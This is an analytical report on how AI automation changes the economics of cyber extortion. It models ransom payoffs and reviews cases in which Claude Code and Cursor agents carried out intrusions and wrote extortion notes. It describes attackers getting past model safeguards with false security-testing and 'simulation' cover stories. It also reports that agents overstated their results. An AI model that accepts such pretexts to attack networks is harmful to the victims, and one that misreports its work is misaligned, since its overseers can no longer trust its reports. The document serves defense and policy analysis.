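# AI-automated extortion and the defenses that remove its payoff

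## How extortion makes money and what automation changes

Cyber extortion is the crime of demanding payment under threat of withholding, destroying or exposing someone's data. Its best-known form uses ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. In data extortion, the criminal steals data and demands payment not to publish it. If the criminal also encrypts the victim's data, this is called double extortion. Sextortion is the threat to share sexual images, real or fake, unless the victim pays or complies.

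*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) dates the idea of ransomware to 1996, when Adam Young and Moti Yung published a proof of concept. Ransomware became widespread in 2013 with CryptoLocker, which took payment in Bitcoin. According to *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023), a group called Maze began exposing victims who refused to pay in November 2019. It used a leak site, a website where a group names victims and publishes stolen data to press them to pay. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported more than 120 ransomware brands active in 2025 in its threat assessment *IOCTA 2026* (2026).

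Criminals now use language models for some of the work of extortion. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so it can carry out several steps in a row. Most of these criminals attack for money, so whether automation makes extortion more common depends largely on how it changes their costs and income.

### From break-in to cash

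An extortion has six stages: access to the victim's systems, theft or encryption of data, the demand, negotiation, payment and laundering. Laundering turns the cryptocurrency that victims pay into money the criminal can spend without revealing where it came from. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) explained in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that a different criminal can carry out each stage and sell the result to the next.

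Access brokers break into networks and sell the access. The buyer is usually an affiliate, a criminal who carries out intrusions with a ransomware group's tools and shares the proceeds with the group. The group's administrators supply the malware and often the leak site, a negotiation service and laundering channels. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80–85% of each ransom, which Europol ranks among the highest shares on the market. Some closed groups, such as Cl0p, do nearly everything themselves.

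The NCSC and NCA found that criminals mostly collect access wherever they can get it, then look through it for organizations that seem worth extorting. Few victims pay, so spending heavily to attack one chosen organization rarely makes sense.

Saving effort this way has also kept attackers' demands crude. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers have had to choose between low-effort, generic attacks on very many people and labor-intensive attacks on one rich target. Ransomware suits the first kind because almost everyone wants their files back. Each machine may well hold something its owner would pay more to protect, but finding it took a person hours of reading.

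Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do that reading, using the Enron emails, a public collection of half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with over 95% correct. A model also found an executive's affair with another employee without human help, which no search for a fixed pattern would find. The conventional scan cost $1.50, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

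Criminals already pay far more than that for similar work. In August 2025 the group DragonForce announced a service that analyzes stolen data and prepares call scripts, letters and reports to use against the victim. According to Europol, the fee can exceed 20% of the ransom, or more than $30,000 on a $150,000 payment. The comparison is loose because a company's stolen files may be far larger and messier than a set of emails, and DragonForce's service includes more than reading them. Still, the price gap is large enough to show why this stage attracts automation.

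Models can also help at earlier stages of extortion. Europol reports that ransomware groups use AI features to attract affiliates, and that AI tools for assembling code make it easier to launch a new ransomware brand. Carlini and colleagues showed that models can find simple flaws in software that human attackers had ignored because too few people use it. They wrote in May 2025, when models were weaker than human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but their argument did not depend on models catching up or being reliable. If one attempt in ten fails because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. The cost of one intrusion run by an AI agent, JadePuffer, has been measured.

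Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* that negotiating takes time and skill that the attacker could use on other victims. Attackers therefore tend to set a low fixed price for small victims and bargain only with those who can pay more. If a language model wrote the messages, attackers could bargain with small victims too. Payment and laundering look harder to automate, because payment depends on the victim's decision and laundering depends on people and services willing to handle the money.

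### A key and a promise of silence

The victim of a double extortion can buy two different things. One is a key that restores the data. The victim can at least partly test the key before paying. In one negotiation transcript, the group Akira offered to decrypt two or three files uploaded by the victim as proof. After paying, the victim soon learns whether the key works on the rest.

Victims who pay usually receive a working decryption key. Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks on organizations between 2019 and 2023, using files from the police and from one incident response firm, which helps victims during an attack. Of the 119 victims who paid, three (2.5%) never received a key and eight (6.7%) received one that came late or worked only partly at first. Nine (7.6%) faced a further demand, typically because the attacker claimed that the first payment covered only some of the servers. One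 company paid about €10,000 and was then asked for roughly €1.3 million. It refused and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery.

Victims also pay to keep stolen data from being published. They cannot verify that the criminal has deleted the data, because the criminal can always keep a copy. Maze told victims who paid that it had deleted their data but gave no conclusive proof. Often the victim cannot even establish that a theft took place. In about half of the cases they examined, Meurs and colleagues (2023) could not determine, even in hindsight, whether data had left the network. Some attackers exploit this doubt by claiming thefts that never happened.

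Two of their cases show how victims decide whether to pay to keep stolen files private. Both victims had backups, and both received a list of the stolen files from the attacker. One saw customer data on the list and paid solely to prevent publication. The other decided that the files did not matter and refused to pay, and the attacker published them.

None of the nine further demands in the 2025 study concerned data that the attacker had failed to delete. This is only mildly reassuring, because a criminal who quietly sells a copy has no reason to contact the victim again, and the study's cases end in January 2023. Europol has since noted reports that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, an alliance of hacking groups, may continue its threats after a victim pays the ransom.

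Extortionists nonetheless now mainly sell a promise not to leak stolen data. Europol observes that companies have become better at recovering lost data, and that many will now pay more readily to prevent a leak than to regain their files. A good backup removes most of a decryption key's value but doesn't stop an attacker from leaking a stolen copy. Opening demands reflect this difference. In the 2023 paper, they averaged about €2.96 million when the attacker had taken data and €467,000 when it had not, though some of that gap probably comes from thieves concentrating on larger victims.

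### The payoff per target

The criminal's side of the bargain fits in one line. Let p be the payment rate, the share of victims who pay, and R the amount a paying victim hands over. The extortionist keeps a share k after partners and launderers have taken theirs. Let c be the cost per target, and e the expected penalty per target: the chance of arrest, seizure or some other sanction, multiplied by the loss it would cause. The expected profit on one target is then

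p·k·R − c − e

A target here is an organization that receives a demand, so c has to include a share of the spending on break-ins that failed. The extortionist breaks even when p·k·R equals c + e. Dividing both sides by k·R gives the break-even payment rate, below which an extortionist loses money on the average target:

break-even payment rate = (c + e) / (k·R)

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. A paying victim hands over $150,000, and the extortionist keeps 60%, or $90,000. An affiliate would have that share left after giving 20% to a ransomware group and 20% to an analysis service. In the table, the $18,000 cost represents an attack that takes skilled people many hours, and the $900 cost represents one that software mostly performs.

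| Cost per target (c) | Expected penalty (e) | Break-even payment rate | Profit per target if 25% pay | Profit per target if 5% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $0 | 20% | $4,500 | −$13,500 |
| $900 | $0 | 1% | $21,600 | $3,600 |
| $900 | $4,500 | 6% | $17,100 | −$900 |

*All figures are invented.*

At the higher cost, extortion becomes unprofitable if the payment rate falls from 25% to 5%. At the lower cost, the same fall removes five-sixths of the profit, but extortion still makes money until the rate drops below 1%. Real payment rates vary a good deal between groups of victims, as the CL0P mass data thefts illustrate, but it is very hard to get the rate below 1% by persuading victims one at a time not to pay.

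The third row adds an expected penalty of $4,500, which could come from a 1% chance per target of losing $450,000. This penalty would raise the break-even rate for an attack that costs $18,000 only from 20% to 25%, but it multiplies the rate for the cheap attack by six. So as attacks get cheaper, the extortionist's decision depends more on the risk of punishment.

Automation may also raise income. If a model reads the stolen files and finds what the victim most fears losing, p and R may both rise. An affiliate who uses a model instead of the analysis service would keep 80% of the ransom rather than 60%, and the 1% threshold would drop to 0.75%.

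The defenses change different parts of the formula. Refusing to pay lowers p, and so does a payment ban, which is a law that forbids some or all victims from paying a ransom. Backups lower p and R when the criminal is selling a key. Insurance rules can lower p or R by limiting what an insurer reimburses. Requiring victims to report attacks may raise e by giving the police evidence. Police action raises e directly. It can also raise c by forcing criminals to replace seized servers, or lower k by confiscating proceeds.

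Misuse detection is an AI provider's monitoring of its own service to find and stop criminal use. It raises c when a criminal loses an account and must rebuild, and it raises e if the provider passes evidence to the police. It doesn't work on open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without a provider seeing how they are used.

Among other things, the formula omits fixed costs, such as writing the malware or building a reputation, which the extortionist pays once regardless of the number of targets. Carlini and colleagues include them in a simple model, where the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. An extortionist with fixed costs of $360,000 and a profit of $3,600 per target needs 100 targets to break even. A police operation that destroys this investment can therefore hurt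 the extortionist even if the profit per target stays positive.

Profit also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of targets, because a person or a program has to negotiate with each victim. In the 237 transcripts that Meurs and colleagues collected, every negotiation that ended in payment took more than ten messages. Launderers can handle only so much money before they attract attention or raise their fees, which lowers k. A gang that breaks into ten times as many networks may then be limited by negotiation or laundering instead.

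Extortionists can also sell stolen data to someone other than the victim. If resale brings in an average of s dollars per target, the break-even rate becomes (c + e − s)/(k·R). With a cost of $900, no penalty and resale income of $900 per target, the break-even rate is zero, so the extortionist covers the costs even if every victim refuses to pay.

### Why one victim's payment harms the next

In an invented example, a company would lose $400,000 by rebuilding its systems but can buy a working key for $150,000, so paying saves it $250,000. The extortionist keeps $90,000, which would cover attacks on five more targets at $18,000 each, or on 100 more at $900 each. Others will bear most of the harm from those attacks, so the company has no reason to count it. Economists call such a side effect an externality.

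Laszka and colleagues built what they believed was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware. Organizations first decide how much effort b to put into backups. A single attacker decides whether to enter the business at all, how hard to attack and what ransom r to demand, the same from everyone. An organization that loses control of its data then pays or refuses. If L is the cost of permanent data loss, better backups shrink the expected loss to L/b, and the victim pays when

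r ≤ L/b

The attacker's profit is the ransom times the expected number of payers, minus the cost of the attack effort and the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. Every backup therefore protects its owner and also lowers the ransom that the attacker can hope to collect. Organizations that decide alone consider only their own protection, so they invest too little in backups.

Laszka and colleagues modeled 100 identical organizations using illustrative parameters. At moderate attack costs, the organizations could deter the attacker if they coordinated their backups, but not if they decided separately. At very high costs, the attacker stayed away regardless. When attacks were cheap, even coordinated organizations could not realistically deter the attacker, though joint investment still reduced their losses. This last case is the most relevant to automation, because better tools make attacks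 cheaper and so move attackers toward the range where backups limit the damage but no longer deter the crime.

The model omits data theft, which its authors acknowledge backups would not deter in the same way. It also assumes that payment restores the files and that every victim faces the same ransom. A uniform ransom described much ransomware fairly well in 2017, but it poorly fits attacks that tailor the demand to each victim.

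Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted two older models of hostage-taking. Their kidnapping game has one criminal and one victim, who would pay at most W to recover the files. The criminal names a demand and the victim may offer less, at the risk that the criminal destroys the files. Let a be the chance of destruction if the victim offers nothing, and q the chance that the police catch the criminal, in which case the victim recovers the ransom. The most profitable demand is

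D = [a/(1 + a)] · [W/(1 − q)]

If a is one half and there is no chance of capture, the demand is a third of W. If a is zero, the demand is zero, because the victim knows that the criminal would rather take a small sum than nothing, so the threat is not credible. A criminal also gains from a reputation for returning files, since victims won't pay someone known to keep files after payment. That prediction agrees with the low rate of missing keys in the Dutch data.

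The basic game assumes that the criminal knows W, which Cartwright and colleagues recognized was unrealistic. A criminal who has to guess will sometimes ask for too much and get nothing, so better information about the victim means more profit. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, by Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, models the same ignorance for stolen data. Attackers who don't know precisely what the data is worth to the victim demand less and earn less, according to the summary of that result in *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang et al., 2025). An AI model that reads the stolen files cheaply would bring real criminals closer to knowing W.

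In Cartwright and colleagues' second game, the deterrence game, the potential victim first spends money on protection, which makes an attack more likely to fail. The criminal then decides whether to attack. Once the files are locked, a victim who values them more than the ransom will pay, so an earlier vow not to pay is not credible. Unlike a business that expects one attack, a government or large firm that expects repeated attacks may have reason to refuse for the sake of its reputation.

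Protection deters the criminal only if the chance that an attack fails reaches C/(F + C), where C is the ransom and F is the criminal's loss from a failed attack. If C is the $90,000 of the earlier example and a failure costs $18,000, defenses must stop 83% of attacks. If a failure costs $900, they must stop 99%. Without considering AI, Cartwright and colleagues likewise found that attacks were already so cheap that only near-perfect protection would deter them, and that everyone faces the threat as long as some victims pay. They concluded that these spillovers justified outside intervention and suggested subsidies for security and backups.

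Both papers model a single round, so they leave out the later attacks that a payment finances. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (Dey and Lahiri, 2025) includes them in a game where several firms face attacks over many periods and each payment raises the chance of a future breach for all of them. If attackers do not adjust to policy, a tax or subsidy can correct the victims' incentives, and a complete ban is unnecessary. Strategic attackers, however, can respond in ways that make victims more inclined to pay than before, and then a ban may be the only remedy.

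Meurs and colleagues prefer a tax on ransoms or a cap on their size, because a ban would impose ruinous costs on victims without usable backups. They expect a cap to improve the victim's bargaining position, since a company could tell the attacker that the law forbids it to pay more. The disagreement is partly about fairness to unprepared victims and partly about how attackers would respond to a tax. Evidence that attackers already vary their prices with the victim's circumstances suggests they would also adjust to a tax.

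## The 2025 data-extortion campaign run with Claude Code

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organizations in several countries and demand money for keeping it private. Claude Code is the company's AI agent, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The actor also took data from a defense contractor and a financial institution. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-2002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", its term for a person or group it has observed abusing AI.

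GTG-2002 relied entirely on the threat to expose victims' files and did not encrypt them. Encryption still appeared in 78% of the extortion cases handled in 2025 by Unit 42, the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, down from 92% in 2024, according to the company's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

### What the agent did and what the person decided

The actor wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code used as background for every exchange. The file listed preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. It also falsely claimed that the actor was testing companies' security under official support contracts. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful tasks, and this cover story made the break-ins look like legitimate work.

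Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways to company networks and sorted the results by country and technology. The actor picked victims opportunistically from these results, much as the NCSC and NCA say human criminals do. Once inside a network, Claude Code located the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the actor on how to reach further systems. It also disguised malicious programs as ordinary software and offered new disguises when the first ones failed. It then extracted and sorted records, including social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents under US arms-export controls.

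The person chose the goal and methods and kept giving instructions during the attacks. Anthropic published simulated versions of the agent's working summaries. These show a person supplying access details, asking for particular databases, and dropping several companies to focus on a government financial institution. Within those instructions, the agent made many choices itself, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

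Anthropic has given differing accounts of how much the human and Claude each did. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted by OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the humans in the earlier extortion case as "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if Claude worked at every stage under close human direction. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, but it gave no such estimate for GTG-2002. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that one person did the work of a team than the claim that the software ran the campaign alone.

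### How the model set demands and wrote notes

After a theft, Claude sorted the stolen records by how the actor could make money from them. It pulled out thousands of individual records with names, addresses, and financial and medical details. It also analyzed the victim's financial data to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

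For each victim, the model produced a "profit plan" that compared ways of using the data. Anthropic's simulated example concerns an organization that depends on donors. The plan lists its budget, cash, investments, salaries and donor records, then sets out four options:

- demand money from the organization, with threats to reveal salaries, sell donor data and alert regulators
- sell the donor records and financial documents to other criminals
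- blackmail major donors one by one
- combine the three, by blackmailing individuals while demanding money from the organization and keeping data sales as a fallback

The model estimated the income from each option in the plan, and for the first option it also estimated the chance of success. It was therefore estimating both the payment rate p and the ransom R in the payoff formula for a single victim.

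Claude then wrote the ransom notes, and the actor set them to appear when the victims' machines started up. The notes gave exact financial figures and employee counts and mentioned the regulations that applied to the victim's industry. Each note had its own contact address, a deadline of 48 to 72 hours and penalties that grew with delay.

A simulated note to a defense contractor lists contract numbers, weapons specifications and employees' tax details, and names who would receive them: export regulators, tax authorities, competitors, customers and newspapers. It presents the six-figure demand as a fraction of what the company would lose through canceled contracts, fines and lawsuits. It offers an inventory of the files and a sample as proof of the theft.

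That offer of proof matters because victims often cannot tell whether a thief has taken anything, as Meurs and colleagues found. In the note, the attacker also promises to delete the data and verify the deletion, but no victim can check that this was done. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers kept their word in 68% of the 2025 cases where they promised something, but that figure includes deletions that were only alleged.

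### Why better demands raise the payoff more than faster break-ins

An extortionist with better software can attack more targets or earn more from each one. Attacking twice as many targets doubles every term in the payoff formula, including the attack cost c and the expected penalty e:

2·(p·k·R − c − e)

Doubling the expected income from the same target doubles only the first term:

2·p·k·R − c − e

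The second result is larger by c + e. If the average attack loses money, doubling the number of attacks doubles the loss, but doubling the income may turn the loss into a profit.

The next table applies this to the invented example from the previous section, in which 5% of victims pay $150,000, the extortionist keeps 60%, an attack costs $900 and there is no expected penalty.

| Change | Profit per target | Gain |
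|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | – |
| Attack cost falls from $900 to $450 | $4,050 | $450 |
| Extortionist sells each victim's data for $900 | $4,500 | $900 |
| Ransom rises by half, to $225,000 | $5,850 | $2,250 |
| Extortionist keeps 100% instead of 60% | $6,600 | $3,000 |
| Payment rate rises from 5% to 10% | $8,100 | $4,500 |

*All figures are invented.*

Reducing the cost of a break-in helps the extortionist most when that cost is high. Cutting it from $18,000 to $900 adds $17,100 in profit per target, more than any change in the table. After that, eliminating the cost entirely would add only another $900, while income can keep rising up to the most the victim would be willing to pay.

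An extortionist who knows what each victim can afford can also collect from victims who would not pay a higher uniform demand. Suppose that ten small organizations would each pay up to $75,000 and one large one would pay up to $500,000. A uniform demand of $75,000 would collect $825,000, while a uniform demand of $500,000 would collect only $500,000, because only the large organization would pay. Demanding each organization's maximum would collect $1.25 million. The gain would be smaller in practice because victims bargain and estimates of what they can pay are wrong.

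Large ransomware groups already adjust their demands to the victim. Palo Alto Networks found a median opening demand of $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.55% of the victim's estimated annual revenue, compared with $1.25 million, or 2% of revenue, in 2024. Its analysts think many groups research what a victim can pay and may ask for a smaller share to make payment more likely. The median payment still rose from $267,500 to $500,000.

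If demands were set at 0.55% of revenue, the range of $75,000 to $500,000 would correspond to revenues of about $14 million to $91 million. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic has not published the victims' sizes, but it suggests that GTG-2002 was tailoring demands to organizations much smaller than those in Palo Alto's caseload. Spending a person's time on victims that small would have been harder to justify. The model could also use internal accounts, which, unlike revenue estimates, show how much cash a victim has on hand.

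Tests by Carlini and colleagues give a rough idea of what this reading costs. Only one of their models reliably spotted the Enron executive's affair, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If reading a victim's files costs $5,000 and the extortionist keeps the whole ransom, the reading pays for itself by raising the chance of payment by about seven percentage points on a $75,000 demand, or one point on a $500,000 demand.

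Other material was far cheaper to search. For at most $15, a model searched 680 recordings of Enron calls and meetings and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. Language made little difference to the model. When the researchers translated a sample of documents, the number of passwords it found varied by no more than 6% between languages, while a conventional scanner found less than a tenth as many in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English. Without such a model, an extortionist with victims in several countries would need people who could read each language.

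A lone operator who uses a model in place of both the ransomware group and the analysis service also keeps all of the ransom except the launderers' cut. In the invented example, that lowers the break-even payment rate from 1% to 0.6% if laundering is free.

The profit plans also matter for defense, because criminals can still make money by selling records or blackmailing donors when the organization refuses to pay. Criminals did both before AI, but both take less work once a model has sorted the records by person and value.

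### A seller of AI-written ransomware

The same Anthropic report describes a criminal who used Claude to build ransomware for sale to other criminals. Anthropic calls the seller GTG-5004 and places them in the United Kingdom. They had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller asked $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a console for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software. The advertisements said the products were for education and research only.

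Anthropic judged that, without Claude, the seller could not have written or fixed the malware's encryption or the features that evade security software. It still described the malware as capable. Writing ransomware used to require knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals, so the case is good evidence that a model can replace that skill.

The effect on the payoff is less clear. A Qilin affiliate who collects $150,000 gives the group $22,500 to $30,000, while a buyer of the $800 kit pays once and keeps any ransom. But the buyer gets no established leak site or negotiators, and still has to break into a network. An unknown brand also has no record of returning files, which Cartwright and colleagues' model suggests would make victims less willing to pay. The low prices are some evidence that working code was not the scarce part of the business, since the seller could have charged far more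 for a kit that reliably produced six-figure ransoms.

It is also unclear whether anyone earned much from the ransomware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter account of the same cases, reports sales to other cybercriminals. Neither account gives the number of buyers or identifies an organization that the ransomware hit.

### What outsiders can check

The biggest unknown in the GTG-2002 case is whether any victim paid, which Anthropic has not reported. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* called the scheme the most profitable of its kind to date, but noted that it was unclear how many victims had paid or how much. The demands show what the actor hoped to earn, but without a payment rate nobody can tell whether the tailored notes worked better than generic ones. Still, the actor did not need many victims to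 pay. If all 17 organizations received a demand, a single payment of $75,000 would have covered costs of about $4,400 per target.

The reported number of victims could be too low or too high. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it would miss any organization that the actor attacked only with other tools. The full report also describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" 17 organizations, and some of those break-ins may have achieved little. In the later espionage case, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not report such errors in the GTG-2002 case, but if Claude made them there, it could also have misread a victim's financial records and set the wrong ransom.

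The dates of the operation are uncertain. The August report places the attacks on the 17 organizations in "just the last month", and The Hacker News (2025) dated the operation to July. Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June, and Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months. The actor may have worked for several months and attacked most of the known victims in a single month, but no source confirms this.

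Outsiders have little evidence to settle these questions. Anthropic banned the actor's accounts and shared technical evidence with partners and authorities, but it did not name the victims or publish the original ransom notes. Its staff reconstructed the profit plan and ransom notes that it released. By contrast, other researchers could examine malware that another Claude user developed, because it appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of its creation.

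Press coverage added no independent evidence about the victims. The Japan Times (2025) and Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* both relied on Anthropic's report. Klein said the actor appeared to be one person outside the United States, and no indictment has become public. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being seen as vigilant about safety, though its report also describes a criminal getting past its safeguards. The company's account is credible on what Claude did, which it could inspect directly, but weaker on what happened to the victims.

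Help Net Security also described PromptLock, apparently a prototype for ransomware that uses a model to decide which files to steal or encrypt, but its discoverers did not consider it an active threat. Better evidence that criminals use AI for extortion comes from Palo Alto Networks, whose staff see attacks from the victim's side. In one case, an unskilled thief had stolen sensitive data without a plan for getting paid. The thief had a language model write an extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics, then recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* reports that the company's researchers named the technique "vibe extortion".

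In another case, the company's negotiators noticed that an extortionist's replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and speed, and suspected the extortionist was using templates or AI. Either would let a criminal bargain with more victims at once, but it isn't possible to tell from the style of the messages which was used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further thefts in which criminals gave Claude a general goal and left the details to it. The cases were chosen because they are notable, not because they are typical. In one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for payment. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A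 Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, through either a ransom or a sale.

Some of these criminals also avoided paying for the AI by stealing victims' access keys to AI services. They used the keys to run attacks on others, in one case for about three weeks, while the victims paid for the computing.

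## Aurora and 3AM: ransomware crews that use AI agents

Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, is a Russian-speaking ransomware group active since April 2026. One of its affiliates left a server open to the internet that held the group's ransomware, a history of typed commands and chat logs showing what the affiliate had asked an AI agent to do. Researchers used a key inside the ransomware to find a ransom negotiation and payments. Anthropic has released nothing comparable about GTG-2002's income.

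The security companies CloudSEK and Gambit Security both published analyses on August 27, 2026. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) calls the analyses independent, but *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) notes that both apparently drew on the same exposed directory. Their agreement is good evidence that the companies read the files correctly, but not that the files were complete. A third company, Sophos, recovered records of the group's AI use in late August.

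### What Cursor did and what people kept for themselves

The affiliate used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX that includes an AI agent. The criminals first got into a network themselves, then gave the agent an objective and either a stolen login or an existing connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* quotes one simple request from Gambit's report, "tell me what rights the user has." In other requests, the criminals specified a tool or told the agent to follow an existing attack plan.

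According to Markovic, the agents mapped victims' networks, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little input from the operators. In some networks they gained control of the domain, the central directory of an organization's accounts and computers. One operator asked an agent to find a victim's backup servers. Destroying backups gives a victim more reason to pay for the decryption key, because it can no longer restore its data from them.

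Gambit found that most of the agent's commands failed on the first attempt. The agent then revised them, sometimes repeatedly. Some tasks eventually succeeded, while others ended with only a report of what the agent had tried. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that the evidence consists of 28 chat sessions, in which the agent performed hundreds of malicious operations after the hackers told it they were running a simulation.

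Failed attempts take little work when software does the retrying, but each one may alert the victim. Hypothetically, if attempts were independent and each had a 20% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success and a 40% chance of at least one alarm. The operators had some sense of this risk. One told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try "other, less noisy, methods".

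People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware. In one Aurora attack investigated by Black Hills Information Security, the criminals flooded employees with email, then phoned them posing as the IT help desk to get remote access. People also set the rules for choosing victims. CloudSEK (2026) found no organization from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, in three months of target lists. Sparing those countries probably lowers the expected penalty e for a Russian-speaking criminal, because the local police face no pressure from victims in their own country.

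Sophos concluded with high confidence that Aurora's creators had also used AI before attacks began, to test whether their tools could evade security software, and had then given similar technology to their associates. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one such operation, which the company found in May 2026 on a rogue device inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against commercial security products. They produced nearly 80 modules, and did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. The agents recorded almost universal success in their notes, but the evidence did not fully support this. The operator, whom Sophos tracks as STAC6994, later deployed ransomware and stole data.

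This kind of work is a fixed cost for the group. The saving on each target is harder to estimate. CloudSEK found that the affiliate repeated the same steps against each victim and relied mostly on unmodified, publicly available attack code. Scripts already automated part of the work, so the agent probably saved less than it would have for someone starting from nothing.

### Seven, ten or more than twenty victims

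Accounts of the affiliate's attacks give different numbers of victims because they count different things.

| Count | Source | Organizations included |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | Reuters | Companies that hackers broke into with Cursor's help |
| 10 | Gambit | Organizations where the affiliate put Cursor's agent to work |
| More than 20 | CloudSEK | Everyone the affiliate compromised from April to July, with or without Cursor |

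These counts are compatible, because the affiliate could have compromised more than twenty organizations, used the agent against ten of them, and left clear evidence of an AI-assisted break-in at seven or more. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* likewise treats the Reuters figure as a count of confirmed breaches and lists it alongside Gambit's ten targets. The agent failed at some of its tasks, so the criminals did not necessarily get what they wanted from every organization they used it against.

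Gambit and CloudSEK also cover different periods. Gambit's ten cases begin on April 8 and end on May 21 according to OODA Loop, or May 26 according to Infosecurity Magazine. CloudSEK's record runs to July and shows Cursor in active use in the last weeks it covers, so the agent may have been involved in more than ten attacks.

The affiliate gained control of the domain, or could work interactively on the victim's machines, at seventeen of the organizations in CloudSEK's total. For some of the others, the evidence shows little more than a successful login. Manufacturers were the largest group of victims, followed closely by food producers, chemical and drug distributors, and consulting firms. CloudSEK thinks the affiliate took whatever access was available.

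Gambit linked eight more victims in six countries to an Aurora operator, with medium confidence. Some of them may already be in CloudSEK's total, so adding the two figures could count them twice. The tracking site Ransomware.Live listed 33 victims for the whole Aurora group in August.

Only four of this affiliate's victims had appeared on Aurora's leak site. The others may have paid, still been negotiating, or never received a demand. In the known cases, Aurora listed victims between two weeks and about two months after the break-in, so some victims of the July attacks could have appeared later. A leak site is therefore a poor measure of how many organizations a criminal has attacked. It also can't be used to calculate a payment rate, because it omits many of the victims who paid.

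### Following the ransom payments

The key in Aurora's ransomware gave CloudSEK access to a finished negotiation between the affiliate and a victim. The negotiation followed a familiar pattern of an opening demand, a deadline tied to publication, and a settlement. CloudSEK does not attribute any of the messages to AI.

The wallet that the affiliate supplied for payment held 7 BTC when CloudSEK examined it. CloudSEK argues that the balance more likely came from several victims than from one, and regards it as a strong sign of significant revenue. But a single ransom could also explain it. At about $71,000 per bitcoin, 7 BTC would equal the median payment of $500,000 that Palo Alto Networks reported for 2025. The balance also doesn't measure total income, since the criminals may have moved earlier payments out of the wallet.

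CloudSEK traced the victim's payment with TRM Labs, a company that follows cryptocurrency through public transaction records. TRM Labs also examined Aurora's transactions more widely and found two confirmed payments by victims, plus two that probably came from other victims. CloudSEK has not published the amounts.

Most of the traced money passed through two collection points before reaching the few places where the criminals cashed out. One payment took a separate route, in which the launderers split off small sums over a series of transfers. Because several criminals use the same main collection points, police or a cryptocurrency exchange could reduce the share k that each of them keeps by freezing funds at one of those points.

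The payments also show how an affiliate and a group divide a ransom. The splits were 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. The Hacker News takes the larger share to be the affiliate's, which puts it between 54% and 79%. CloudSEK's informants said the two sides negotiate the cut for each victim, based on the ransom and factors such as the victim's revenue. CloudSEK also warns that money from both sides mixes again later, so the first split may not be a clean division between affiliate and group.

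If The Hacker News is right, Aurora's affiliates keep less than Qilin's, who receive 80–85%. On the invented $150,000 ransom from the earlier examples, an Aurora affiliate would receive $81,000 to $118,500 before paying for anything else. The break-even payment rate would then be:

- 0.8% to 1.1% if an attack costs $900 per target
- 15% to 22% if an attack costs $18,000 per target

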